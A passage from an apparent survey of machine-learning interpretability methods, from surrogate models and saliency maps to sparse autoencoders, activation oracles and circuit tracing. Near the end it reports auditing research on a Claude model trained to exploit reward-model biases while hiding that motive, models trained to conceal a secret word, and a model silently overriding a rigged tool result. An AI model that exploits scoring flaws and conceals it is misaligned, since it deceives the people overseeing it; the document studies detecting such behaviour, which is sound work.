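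The fourth premise also has little support outside tables of data. Rudin accepts that deep learning is far ahead in computer vision, and proposes making the network itself partly interpretable. Rudin's colleagues added a final layer that compares parts of a photo with parts of training photos, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow, and adds up the similarities to choose a label. These networks were about as accurate as the original networks. A person can see which parts were matched, but a deep network still calculates the similarities, so it is harder to see why it rates two heads as similar.

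Elton (2020), in *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, replied that most of the best vision systems are not readable in Rudin's sense. Even heavily compressed networks need at least 100,000 parameters to do well on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photos. Elton expects models of language to be hard to read too, because a model of messy data will be messy.

### Toy models

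Scientists often learn from models they know are false. In a simple model of a gas, the molecules are infinitely small and never collide, but the model still explains why the pressure rises when the volume shrinks. Páez argues in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that small decision trees and rule lists can help people understand opaque models in a similar way.

The philosopher Páez holds that understanding a model means being able to use it and to work out how its output would change if the input were different. A surrogate can provide this understanding without being exact, but it must match the model reasonably well, and user studies must confirm that people can understand it.

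This is a good answer to the claim that an inexact explanation is worthless, but surrogates lack some advantages of scientific toy models. A physicist knows which assumptions about the gas are false and roughly when they matter, such as at high pressure, while someone reading a surrogate usually doesn't know where it departs from the original. A physicist can also improve the gas model by adding the collisions back in, but as Páez notes, adding all the missing detail to a surrogate would turn it back into the opaque model.

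Páez thinks auditors checking for unlawful criteria and patients wanting to lower their risk can benefit from surrogates. Both cases are difficult for the argument. An auditor needs to know which features the model uses, and Páez accepts that a surrogate may use different ones. The patient example uses the tree that Bastani and colleagues extracted from their diabetes model. The tree rated some patients as lower risk if they had a fungal nail infection, which is not a sensible goal for a patient. It showed what would change the model's prediction, but changing the prediction may have no effect on the patient's health.

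### Lower fidelity for some groups

A surrogate that matches a model "reasonably well" on average can match it less well for some groups of people. In *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained opaque models on four datasets and explained them with LIME, SHAP, additive models and small decision trees. They measured fidelity separately for each sex or race. The table shows how many percentage points below average the fidelity was for the worst-served group when the opaque model was a neural network.

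| Prediction | Groups compared | LIME | Additive model | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 | Sex | 6.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 21.4 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| Death in intensive care | Sex | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Reoffending | Race | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The gaps were large for the bar exam and mostly small elsewhere. LIME's fidelity for the income network differed by 20.6 points between men and women, although the group with lower fidelity was only 6.9 points below the average. These figures imply that this group was about two-thirds of the people, so the problem can affect majorities too. SHAP had no gaps when it used every feature, because its scores always add up to the model's output, but gaps appeared when the researchers kept only some of the features.

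Balagopalan and colleagues also proved that errors of this kind can hide bias. Suppose a model approves 60% of men and 40% of women, while its surrogate approves 55% of men and 45% of women. The gap is 20 points in the model but only 10 in the surrogate, so anyone judging the model by the surrogate would think it half as unequal as it is. Someone can also deliberately make a surrogate look more reassuring than the model it describes.

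The researchers tried to close the gaps by retraining LIME's surrogates with more weight on the cases they got wrong the first time. This helped on three of the four datasets, but gaps of 1 to 2 points sometimes remained. Training the trees on equal numbers of people from each group mostly didn't help.

### Failure on new data

A simplified model can also match the original on familiar inputs but behave differently on new ones. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied this in small Transformers, the type of network behind large language models. They simplified one component of a trained network and kept the rest, rather than fitting new models from scratch.

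One task was to close brackets correctly in strings such as "([]{})", with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. It does this with attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position with a list for each earlier position and uses the results to weight each earlier symbol.

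Friedman and colleagues compressed these lists to as few as four numbers. On strings with familiar patterns of opening and closing brackets, the simplified network gave the same answer as the original nearly 100% of the time. On strings with new patterns, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified network often gave different answers. The compressed lists seemed to keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth was odd or even, but lose finer details that weren't needed for the familiar strings.

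A different simplification, which gave all the weight to a single earlier symbol, had the opposite fault. It matched the original well even on new patterns. But on strings with deeper nesting than any in the training data, where the original was about 75% accurate, the simplified network was slightly more accurate. A developer who tested only the simplified version would overestimate the original's accuracy on them.

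The researchers also trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code. The simplified versions matched these networks less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The difference was small for spaces and keywords but larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one component reduced agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as little as 61% for unfamiliar languages. Agreement showed no such drop for Java code with deeper nesting.

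These networks were small, and simplifying several components at once might have larger effects. Fidelity doesn't always fall on new data. Eshbaugh's linear surrogate for Californian house prices matched its network about as well outside the training range as inside it. But a high score on familiar data isn't enough to tell whether fidelity will hold on new data.

### Do networks follow rules at all?

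Elton argues that no set of human-readable rules will ever describe how a deep network really works, however well it matches the network's outputs. The argument starts from double descent. As a network gets larger, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, as traditional statistics predicts, but beyond a certain size the error falls again. Networks in this range can fit every training example exactly and still do well on new ones. Elton concludes that they work by interpolating, or filling in smoothly between the examples they have seen, rather than by extracting a few general rules.

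The conclusion doesn't follow, because many different functions pass through the same training examples, and some of them are simple rules. A network that has learned to tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s fits its training examples perfectly while following a rule that a two-state machine can express. Elton also cites an experiment in which networks memorised random labels for photos. Random labels follow no rule, so the experiment shows that networks can memorise, but not what they do when there is a rule to learn.

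The bracket-matching networks are evidence against the strongest version of the claim. Friedman and colleagues found that the networks' solution resembled a human-written algorithm for the same task. One layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the next used that depth to find the open bracket. The networks also chose about three-quarters of the tested closing brackets correctly in strings nested more deeply than any in the training data, although Elton says that networks can't extrapolate.

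Elton's conclusion is more plausible for photos and ordinary language, where nobody has found a short set of rules that works. This is because the tasks are complex, and double descent adds little to the argument. An accurate summary of what a network does on these tasks may be too long to read.

### When explanations disagree

Users often have several explanations of the same prediction to choose from. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Twenty-two almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They paid little attention to differences in the scores themselves, since LIME and SHAP use different scales. They were more concerned when the methods chose different top features, ranked them differently, or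 disagreed about whether a feature counted for or against the prediction.

Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. The simplest compares the top $k$ features from two methods, $T_a$ and $T_b$:

$$\text{feature agreement}=\frac{|T_a\cap T_b|}{k}$$

Stricter versions count a feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign or both. The researchers applied them to LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use a network's gradients.

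On a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of explanation methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top 11 words. Feature agreement was higher on the COMPAS data, but those records have only seven features, and the researchers compared the top five. Two random lists of five would share about 3.6 features on average, for a score of 0.71. For photos, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90, while two of the gradient methods' rankings of individual pixels had a correlation of only 0.001.

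Han and colleagues showed that such methods describe the model over different neighbourhoods, so two methods can disagree and both be correct. But users rarely choose between them on that basis. Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to about 25 researchers and practitioners, and asked which they would rely on and how they settled disagreements in their own work. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

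*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training a network so that explanation methods agree about it more often. Users would then have to choose between conflicting explanations less often, but two methods that agree can both be wrong.

### Equally good surrogates

Even a single method can produce several explanations that fit equally well. *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation* (2022) reports extracting a small tree 100 times with a method meant to give stable results. On breast cancer data, the trees did not all have the same structure.

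Some of this variation comes from random sampling, and larger samples reduce it. They don't help when two features always go together, like income and postcode in the lender's records, because trees that split on either one have the same fidelity. Páez says that many surrogates can be equally good because there is no known ground truth to choose between them. But a developer who can run the original model on a case that separates the two features can often choose between the surrogates.

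H2O warns in its documentation that the original model may be only one of several that are about equally accurate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes earlier findings that such models can have different explanations for the same prediction.

Rudin's readable models aren't unique either. *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees* (2022) presents a program that lists every small tree that is nearly as accurate as the best one, which lets researchers check whether a feature matters in all of them or only in some. A lender's choice among these trees is somewhat arbitrary, but the lender then uses the chosen tree to make decisions, so its rules are the actual reasons for them.

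### Can people use the explanations?

There are many methods for explaining models, but relatively few user studies of the explanations. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated one popular type of explanation, and only 36 of those papers included a user study.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether explanations help people predict what a model will do. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They used two networks, one that rated film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted incomes. Students studied 16 examples of a network's predictions and then predicted its answers for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the answers for the new cases again. In a second test, students saw a case with the network's prediction and predicted what the network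 would do after a small change to the case.

The design avoided several weaknesses of earlier tests. Students made predictions about different examples from the ones explained, so an explanation couldn't give away the answer. The model was wrong on half the cases, so guessing the true answer didn't help. Students also had to answer every question, whereas the earlier test of anchors let participants say "I don't know".

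Hase and Bansal compared LIME, anchors, two other methods, and a combination of all four. Only two improvements were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income network by 11 percentage points, from about 71%. An explanation that pointed to a similar typical case raised accuracy on the changed cases by 9.5 points, from about 63%. The researchers made 20 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one significant result in 20 on average, so even these two are uncertain. But most margins of error were around 9 or 10 points, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

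Students also rated the explanations, but their ratings didn't predict how much the explanations helped with the changed cases. The combined explanations got some of the highest ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions. A company that asks customers whether they like its explanations may therefore learn little about whether they understand its model.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) studied models that were readable to begin with, so its results also bear on Rudin's remedy. In four experiments with 3,800 people in total, participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and participants either saw its weights or saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference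 in their answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

People who could see the model's weights were also worse at spotting a serious mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. They corrected this price less than people who couldn't see the weights. The researchers found the same result in a second experiment, in which they reduced the prices to levels typical of the rest of the United States.

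The researchers suspected that the extra information had distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants estimated the prices themselves before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than those who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that the apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

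## 2013 to 2026: methods designed to explain

Rudin accepted that deep networks were far ahead of readable models in computer vision. That lead dates from 2012, when a network called AlexNet beat its rivals by a wide margin at recognising objects in photos. Bau calls the effect on interpretability research an "earthquake". Developers saw how much accuracy they could gain by accepting networks with many layers of internal values that nobody had designed to be readable.

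Surrogates suited these networks badly. A rule about the brightness of one pixel explains little, and so does a rule about one of the word pieces that language models read, which may be only a few letters long. Researchers also had less reason to treat a network as a closed box, because they usually had access to all of it. They could record its activations, the numbers its units produce for a given input, and compute its gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input or an activation changes slightly. Many of them wanted to build better networks, and *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) says that doing so without knowing how networks work is a matter of trial and error.

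Matching a network's outputs can't show how it works. Bau traces the alternative, studying the network's internals, back to 1986, when the researchers who popularised today's method of training networks examined the weights of one that recognised symmetrical rows of pixels and found an algorithm they could understand. In a simple example of such an algorithm, a unit gives four on-or-off pixels the weights 1, 2, −2 and −1, then adds up the weights of the pixels that are on. Mirror-image pixels cancel out, so the total is zero for every symmetrical row and for no other. A decision tree could give the right answer for every row by comparing the pixels one at a time, but it wouldn't show that the network uses addition. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) calls the study of a network's internals "inner" interpretability.

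### Saliency maps

The first widely used gradient method still relied on a simple model. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear image classifier, where the size of a pixel's weight shows how much the pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to one particular photo $I_0$ its score for a class $c$ is approximately

$$S_c(I)\approx w^{T}I+b,\qquad w=\left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

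The weights $w$ are the gradients of the score with respect to the pixels. A saliency map shows their absolute values as an image, using the largest value across the three colour channels for each pixel.

This is a local linear surrogate like LIME's, but with the neighbourhood shrunk to a single point. Its weights are derivatives, which can be computed in one backward pass through the network, without generating altered copies of the input or fitting a regression.

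Simonyan and colleagues tested their saliency maps by using them to locate objects. Their network was trained only on image labels, without object locations. Boxes drawn from its maps had an error rate of 46.4% in a 2013 contest, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with locations. The maps did well for a by-product of classification, but locating an object is a different task from finding what the network relied on. An accurate map for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow would highlight the snow and locate the wolf badly.

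### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures only how the output changes near one point, so it can miss an input's importance when the output has levelled off. Suppose a network's output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a saliency map assigns $x$ no importance, even though the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by adding up gradients along a straight line from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input $x$. The score for feature $i$ is

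$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In practice, the developer takes between 20 and 300 steps along the line, computes the gradient at each, averages the gradients, and multiplies the result by the change in the feature's value.

The earlier model, which multiplies its two inputs, has gradients of 3 and 1 at the point (1, 3). Along the straight line from a baseline of (0, 0) to that point, the gradient for the first input rises steadily from 0 to 3, averaging 1.5, and the gradient for the second rises from 0 to 1, averaging 0.5. Multiplying each average by the distance its input moves gives both inputs a score of 1.5 (1.5 × 1 and 0.5 × 3).

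The scores add up to 3, the model's output. For any network that meets mild mathematical conditions, the scores sum to the difference between the network's outputs for the input and the baseline. This property, called completeness, also gives users a simple way to check whether they have taken enough steps.

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. If a model outputs the smaller of its two inputs, integrated gradients gives all the credit at (1, 3) to the first input, because it is smaller all along the line. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective". They had turned to axioms because they couldn't determine from experiments whether an odd explanation was the fault of the model or the explanation method. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients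 Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that other researchers had found counterexamples to the original claims that the method was unique, and offer new sets of axioms that do identify it uniquely.

The baseline also matters. With a black baseline, a black pixel hasn't moved, so it scores zero however much the network depends on it.

Researchers have nonetheless used the method to find real faults. In a network that predicted how molecules behave, atoms with different neighbours received identical scores, which helped Sundararajan and colleagues find an error in the network's design. In another that sorted questions by the type of answer they needed, the name "charles" counted as a sign of a yes-or-no question. But Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't explain how features interact or what logic the network follows.

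### Explanations that ignore the model

Attribution methods multiplied, and people often chose between them by how convincing the pictures looked. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests that any explanation of a network should pass. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels, which it has to memorise. If the explanation hardly changes, it can't reveal much about what the original network learned.

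Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer to produce a coarser map. Guided BackProp failed because its maps stayed almost the same even when the weights were random. It produces much cleaner pictures than plain gradients by discarding negative values as it works back through the network, but those pictures looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model.

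With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several groups of layers had lost their training, because the method multiplies gradients by the input image. But the scores' signs changed so much that their ranking soon had no correlation with the original one, which a person looking at the picture could easily miss.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images may have caused some of the failures. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its picture, so even a random network's map might reasonably highlight it. They designed tasks in which the right map was known and differed from the map expected for an untrained network. In one, each image combined two photos, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided BackProp passed this test because it highlighted both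 photos for an untrained network but only the espresso for the trained one.

Yona and Greenfeld agree that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that the checks may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) supports this by showing that uninformative maps can easily get high scores. Failing on one set of images is therefore a reason for suspicion, and passing is a minimum requirement. Researchers continue to use the checks on new image models, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025).

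Most surrogates would pass such tests automatically, because they are trained on the network's outputs, which change when its weights do. Attribution methods are faster than surrogates and have access to the network's internals, but they lack a surrogate's fidelity score.

### Probes and concept vectors

A saliency map shows which pixels mattered, but not what about them mattered. Other methods search the network's activations for concepts that people already have words for, such as stripes or nouns.

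*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced the basic tool, the probe. A researcher runs the network on labelled examples, records the activations at one layer, and trains a linear classifier to predict the labels from them. If the classifier succeeds on new examples, the layer contains information about the labels. In the 2016 experiments, the classes became easier to separate with each deeper layer. The probe is an ordinary readable model, but it isn't a surrogate, because it learns to predict the researcher's labels rather than the network's outputs.

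Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, added a test of whether the information affects the output. To ask whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, the user supplies photos of striped things and random photos, and trains a linear classifier to separate their activations. The direction that leads most directly from "random" to "striped" is the concept activation vector, $v$. The method then measures how the zebra score $h$ changes when a zebra photo's activations $f(x)$ move slightly in that direction:

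$$S(x)=\nabla h\big(f(x)\big)\cdot v$$

The final score is the share of zebra photos for which $S(x)$ is positive. If more stripes would raise the zebra score for 80 photos out of 100, the final score is 0.8. It depends only on the direction of the effect, so a tiny influence counts as much as a large one.

Any set of photos, even a random one, produces some vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the process, typically 500 times with different random photos, and discard a concept if its scores don't differ significantly from 0.5. Sometimes 30 photos of a concept were enough. Their results linked red with fire engines and stripes with zebras, as expected, but also linked women with aprons.

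To test the method against a known answer, the researchers trained networks on photos of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each photo. In some training sets the word always matched the photo, and in others it was often wrong. They then removed the words at test time to see whether each network had relied on the picture or the caption, and the concept scores closely matched the results. People did much worse with saliency maps. Fifty crowd workers, using maps from integrated gradients and a similar method, correctly identified whether the picture or the caption mattered more only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

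Unlike surrogate trees, concept vectors let people ask about things that have no column in the data, but somebody has to think of the concept first.

### Information that the network doesn't use

A successful probe is easy to overinterpret. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes networks trained on tasks that did or didn't require a linguistic property, such as verb tense. Probes found the property about equally well in both groups of networks.

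In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore removed the information from BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. They trained a linear probe on the layer, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this on what remained until no linear probe could beat guessing the most common label. Because deleting any directions can do damage, they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. All figures are percentages.

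| Property | Guessing the most common label | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 13.2 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Broad part of speech | 31.8 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names of people, places etc. | 86.1 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

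A probe could identify the starts of phrases far better than chance, but removing this information did not harm BERT's performance, whereas removing information about parts of speech harmed it greatly. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy had almost no relationship with how much BERT's performance depended on the property.

BERT's input included the word in these tests. When Elazar and colleagues hid it, as in BERT's original training, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy by just under one point. BERT might also use phrase boundaries in an earlier layer and no longer use them in the last one. The result for detailed parts of speech is harder to interpret, because removing that information took 585 directions, and removing that many random directions lowered accuracy by almost 38 points.

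As with the lender's postcodes, a researcher finds out what matters by changing one thing and observing the result. With access to the network's internals, the researcher can change one internal property without inventing a new applicant or sentence.

### Circuits and sparse autoencoders

Researchers could also use intervention to test explanations of how a network computes its answer. A circuit is a small group of internal parts that together do a recognisable job, like the two layers that found the open bracket in the bracket-matching network. To confirm a proposed circuit, a researcher changes the activity of one part and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If the symmetry network works by cancelling pixels, raising the unit's total from 0 to 1 should make the network reject a symmetrical row, even though no pixel has changed. Researchers can't test a question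 in a surrogate tree this way, because the question needn't correspond to anything inside the network.

Circuits are hard to find in large networks, partly because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders try to break a network's activations into parts with clearer meanings. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that turns an activation vector $h$ into a long list of feature strengths $f_i$, most of them zero, and then rebuilds $h$ by adding up a learned direction $d_i$ for each feature. In its standard form, training minimises

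$$\Big\|h-\sum_i f_i d_i\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i,\qquad f_i\ge 0$$

where each $d_i$ has length 1. The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation, and the second is a charge for using features.

Suppose the activation (3, 4) is common. Two features pointing along the axes can rebuild it exactly with strengths of 3 and 4, for a penalty of $7\lambda$. A single feature pointing in its direction needs a strength of 5, for a penalty of only $5\lambda$. Training therefore tends to give common patterns their own features. Nobody supplies the concepts, but a person or a language model has to work out afterwards what each feature means, usually by reading the texts that activate it most strongly.

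*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one use of such features at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve an arithmetic problem using a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The researchers traced how features influenced the output and found that an "ends in 91" feature was already active while the model read the question, and that it outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result. Comparing outputs alone would not have shown that the model had worked out the answer in advance.

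Results on practical tasks have been less encouraging. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes were better than sparse autoencoders at recognising harmful intent in prompts unlike the training examples, and said it would give the autoencoders lower priority. Defenders of the method replied that sparse autoencoders can find concepts nobody had thought to look for, whereas someone has to name a concept before a probe can be trained to detect it.

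Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' results test that reply. They had an AI agent audit a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motive. The model's developers had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 supposed biases in the systems that score AI answers, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit most of these biases and hide that it was doing so. The auditing agent succeeded if it discovered that the model knew it was exploiting scoring errors.

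A sparse autoencoder trained on general text didn't reliably help. It had features for individual quirks, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting them. In an earlier audit, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the model's own data, including the fake documents. Sparse autoencoders may therefore find mainly what is common in their training text, which makes them less useful for discovering surprises. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, but they also use sparse autoencoder features to check that method's output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says that such tools taught the company a great deal but "don't speak for themselves".

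### Models that describe activations in words

The newest family of methods uses one language model to put another's activations into words. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) insert the activations into the processing of the explaining model, or oracle, at placeholder positions in a prompt, followed by a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle learns from about a million examples with known answers. In each, it must answer a question about hidden instructions given to the model being explained, answer a yes-or-no question about a text, or supply the words just before or after the activations.

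The main tests used models that withheld information. One set of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that examined the model's internals. Across three such tasks, it did at least as well as every earlier internal method. On one of them, however, the much simpler method of making the model continue a sentence such as "The secret is" worked better.

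An oracle may also answer correctly without using the activations. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested earlier methods of this kind on questions such as which currency a country uses. A describing model trained for the job and given activations from Llama 3 was right 64% of the time, and so was an ordinary copy of Llama 3 that saw only the text. The describing model could be recovering the text from the activations and then answering from its own knowledge. When Li and colleagues gave the describing model different knowledge from the model it described, the descriptions often reflected the describing model's knowledge.

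Karvonen and colleagues tried to rule this out by training models on facts the oracle had never seen about invented people, such as Maria Silva's favourite food. From activations for "My name is Maria Silva", the oracles for three open models answered about 14% of such questions correctly, compared with 5% without oracle training, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35% correctly. So the oracles extract something that only the other model knows, but they are usually wrong. They also tend to answer even when they have little evidence. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, still list invented details and vagueness as problems, and describe the capability gains from their own improvements as marginal. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) adds that an oracle's stated confidence doesn't reflect the uncertainty in its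 activations. Work on oracles continues, and *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) includes one that reads every layer of a model with 27 billion parameters.

Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, don't need known answers. One language model turns an activation $h$ into a short text $z$, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Both learn by reducing the average of

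$$\|h-\text{AR}(z)\|^2$$

where AR is the rebuilding model. The researchers report the share of the variation in the activations that survives the round trip, which is the same calculation as the $R^2$ for a surrogate's fidelity. It rose from between 0.3 and 0.4 after initial training on text summaries to between 0.6 and 0.8.

A high score would mean little if the texts were a private code between the two models. Paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French lowered the score only slightly, so most of the useful information seems to be in their ordinary meaning. The researchers also tested whether editing a text could be used to change Claude's output. Before Claude wrote the second line of a couplet, the text for its activations mentioned a rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the text, rebuilt the activation from it, and shifted Claude's own activations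 in the direction of the change. About half the time, the new line ended in a mouse-related rhyme.

The texts often contain false details. For example, one text about a passage on Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentioned. General themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recur over several neighbouring words are more likely to be true. These findings are based on claims about the input, which anyone can check more directly than claims about what the model was "thinking".

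The method has been most useful for suggesting where to look. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and Russian appeared in the texts long before the answer began. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the answer. In the audit of the model with the hidden motive, agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the motive without seeing any of the training data. But they didn't find significantly more of the individual quirks, and an autoencoder trained on a later layer missed the connecting idea.

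A paragraph describing an activation is easier to read than a 31-node surrogate tree, but harder to check against the model. Anyone can run a new case through the tree and compare its answer with the model's. With a description in words, a reader must first work out what answer it implies for that case.

### How far the field has moved

For images and language, researchers have moved away from fitting a readable model to a network's outputs, but the newer methods still often contain simple models. A saliency map is a linear approximation, a probe is a linear classifier, and a sparse autoencoder imperfectly reconstructs a network's activations. Researchers now use these tools to study particular parts of a network, and increasingly check the results by intervening on the network.

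The reasons for the shift apply much less to data in tables. A lender's columns already have names that people understand, so there is less need to search for concepts inside the model. An outside auditor may also lack access to the model's activations. Bau reported in 2024 that people still use decision trees and additive models for such data, and that research on both continues. Neural additive models, for example, use a small network to learn a curve for each column, and readers can still plot the curve. Work on extracting trees and improving LIME also continued into 2026.

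Even for language models, examining a model's internals isn't always worth the effort. Karvonen and colleagues found that an activation oracle could detect when a model was making up an answer, but simple prompting also worked well.

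## 2024 to 2026: simplified stand-ins for large language models

The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret. From 2024, researchers increasingly trained a more readable component to imitate part of the network, then traced circuits through that component instead. Others, who could only query a model, fitted stand-ins to its answers, much as Craven had done with TREPAN. Both groups had to show that what they learned from the stand-in was also true of the original.

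### Transcoders

A Transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between words, and multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which use thousands of units to process each word's activations separately. Sparse autoencoders can split the activations before and after an MLP into readable features, but they don't show how the MLP turns one set of features into the other.

A transcoder imitates the calculation itself. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained one to take an MLP's input $h$ and predict its output $y$. In its standard form,

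$$z=\max(0,\,W_{\text{in}}h+b),\qquad \hat y=W_{\text{out}}z+c$$

where each $z_i$ is the strength of one feature. As with a sparse autoencoder, training reduces the squared error while charging for the features used, but a sparse autoencoder rebuilds its own input.

Every feature reads from one direction in the activations and writes to another, so a single number describes the direct effect of one feature on a later one. If the earlier feature adds (2, 1) to the activations and the later one reads them with weights (3, −1), the effect is 2 × 3 + 1 × (−1) = 5 for each unit of the earlier feature's strength.

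A transcoder is therefore a global surrogate for one layer, and researchers fit it in the usual way, to the layer's recorded inputs and outputs. It is far too large to read in full, so a person can read only the features that are active on a given word. The transcoders in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), a study of whether models plan ahead, have 163,840 features each.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda trained transcoders on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least as sparse, faithful and readable as sparse autoencoders. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) improved transcoders by adding a linear path from input to output, so the features only need to capture what that path does not.

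### Circuit tracing, step by step

In March 2025, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this from single layers to whole models. They worked at Anthropic on a small 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their method has five steps:

1. Train a cross-layer transcoder. Its features read the activations at one layer, but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If $a^k$ lists the feature strengths at layer $k$, the prediction for layer $\ell$ is
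$$\hat y^{\ell}=\sum_{k=1}^{\ell}W^{k\to\ell}a^{k}$$
2. Build a replacement model by swapping every MLP for the transcoder's predictions. The attention layers stay as they are.
3. Correct the replacement model for one prompt. Run the original on the prompt, fix the attention patterns and scaling factors at the values it used, and add an error term $y^\ell-\hat y^\ell$ wherever the transcoder's prediction was off.
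4. Draw an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's words, the active features, the error terms and the possible next words. An arrow from one feature to another shows the first feature's strength multiplied by its effect on the second. With attention and scaling fixed, the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.
5. Test the graph by changing features in the original model and checking whether the effects match.

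The cross-layer design makes the graphs shorter. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version needed only Copenhagen features from the first layer.

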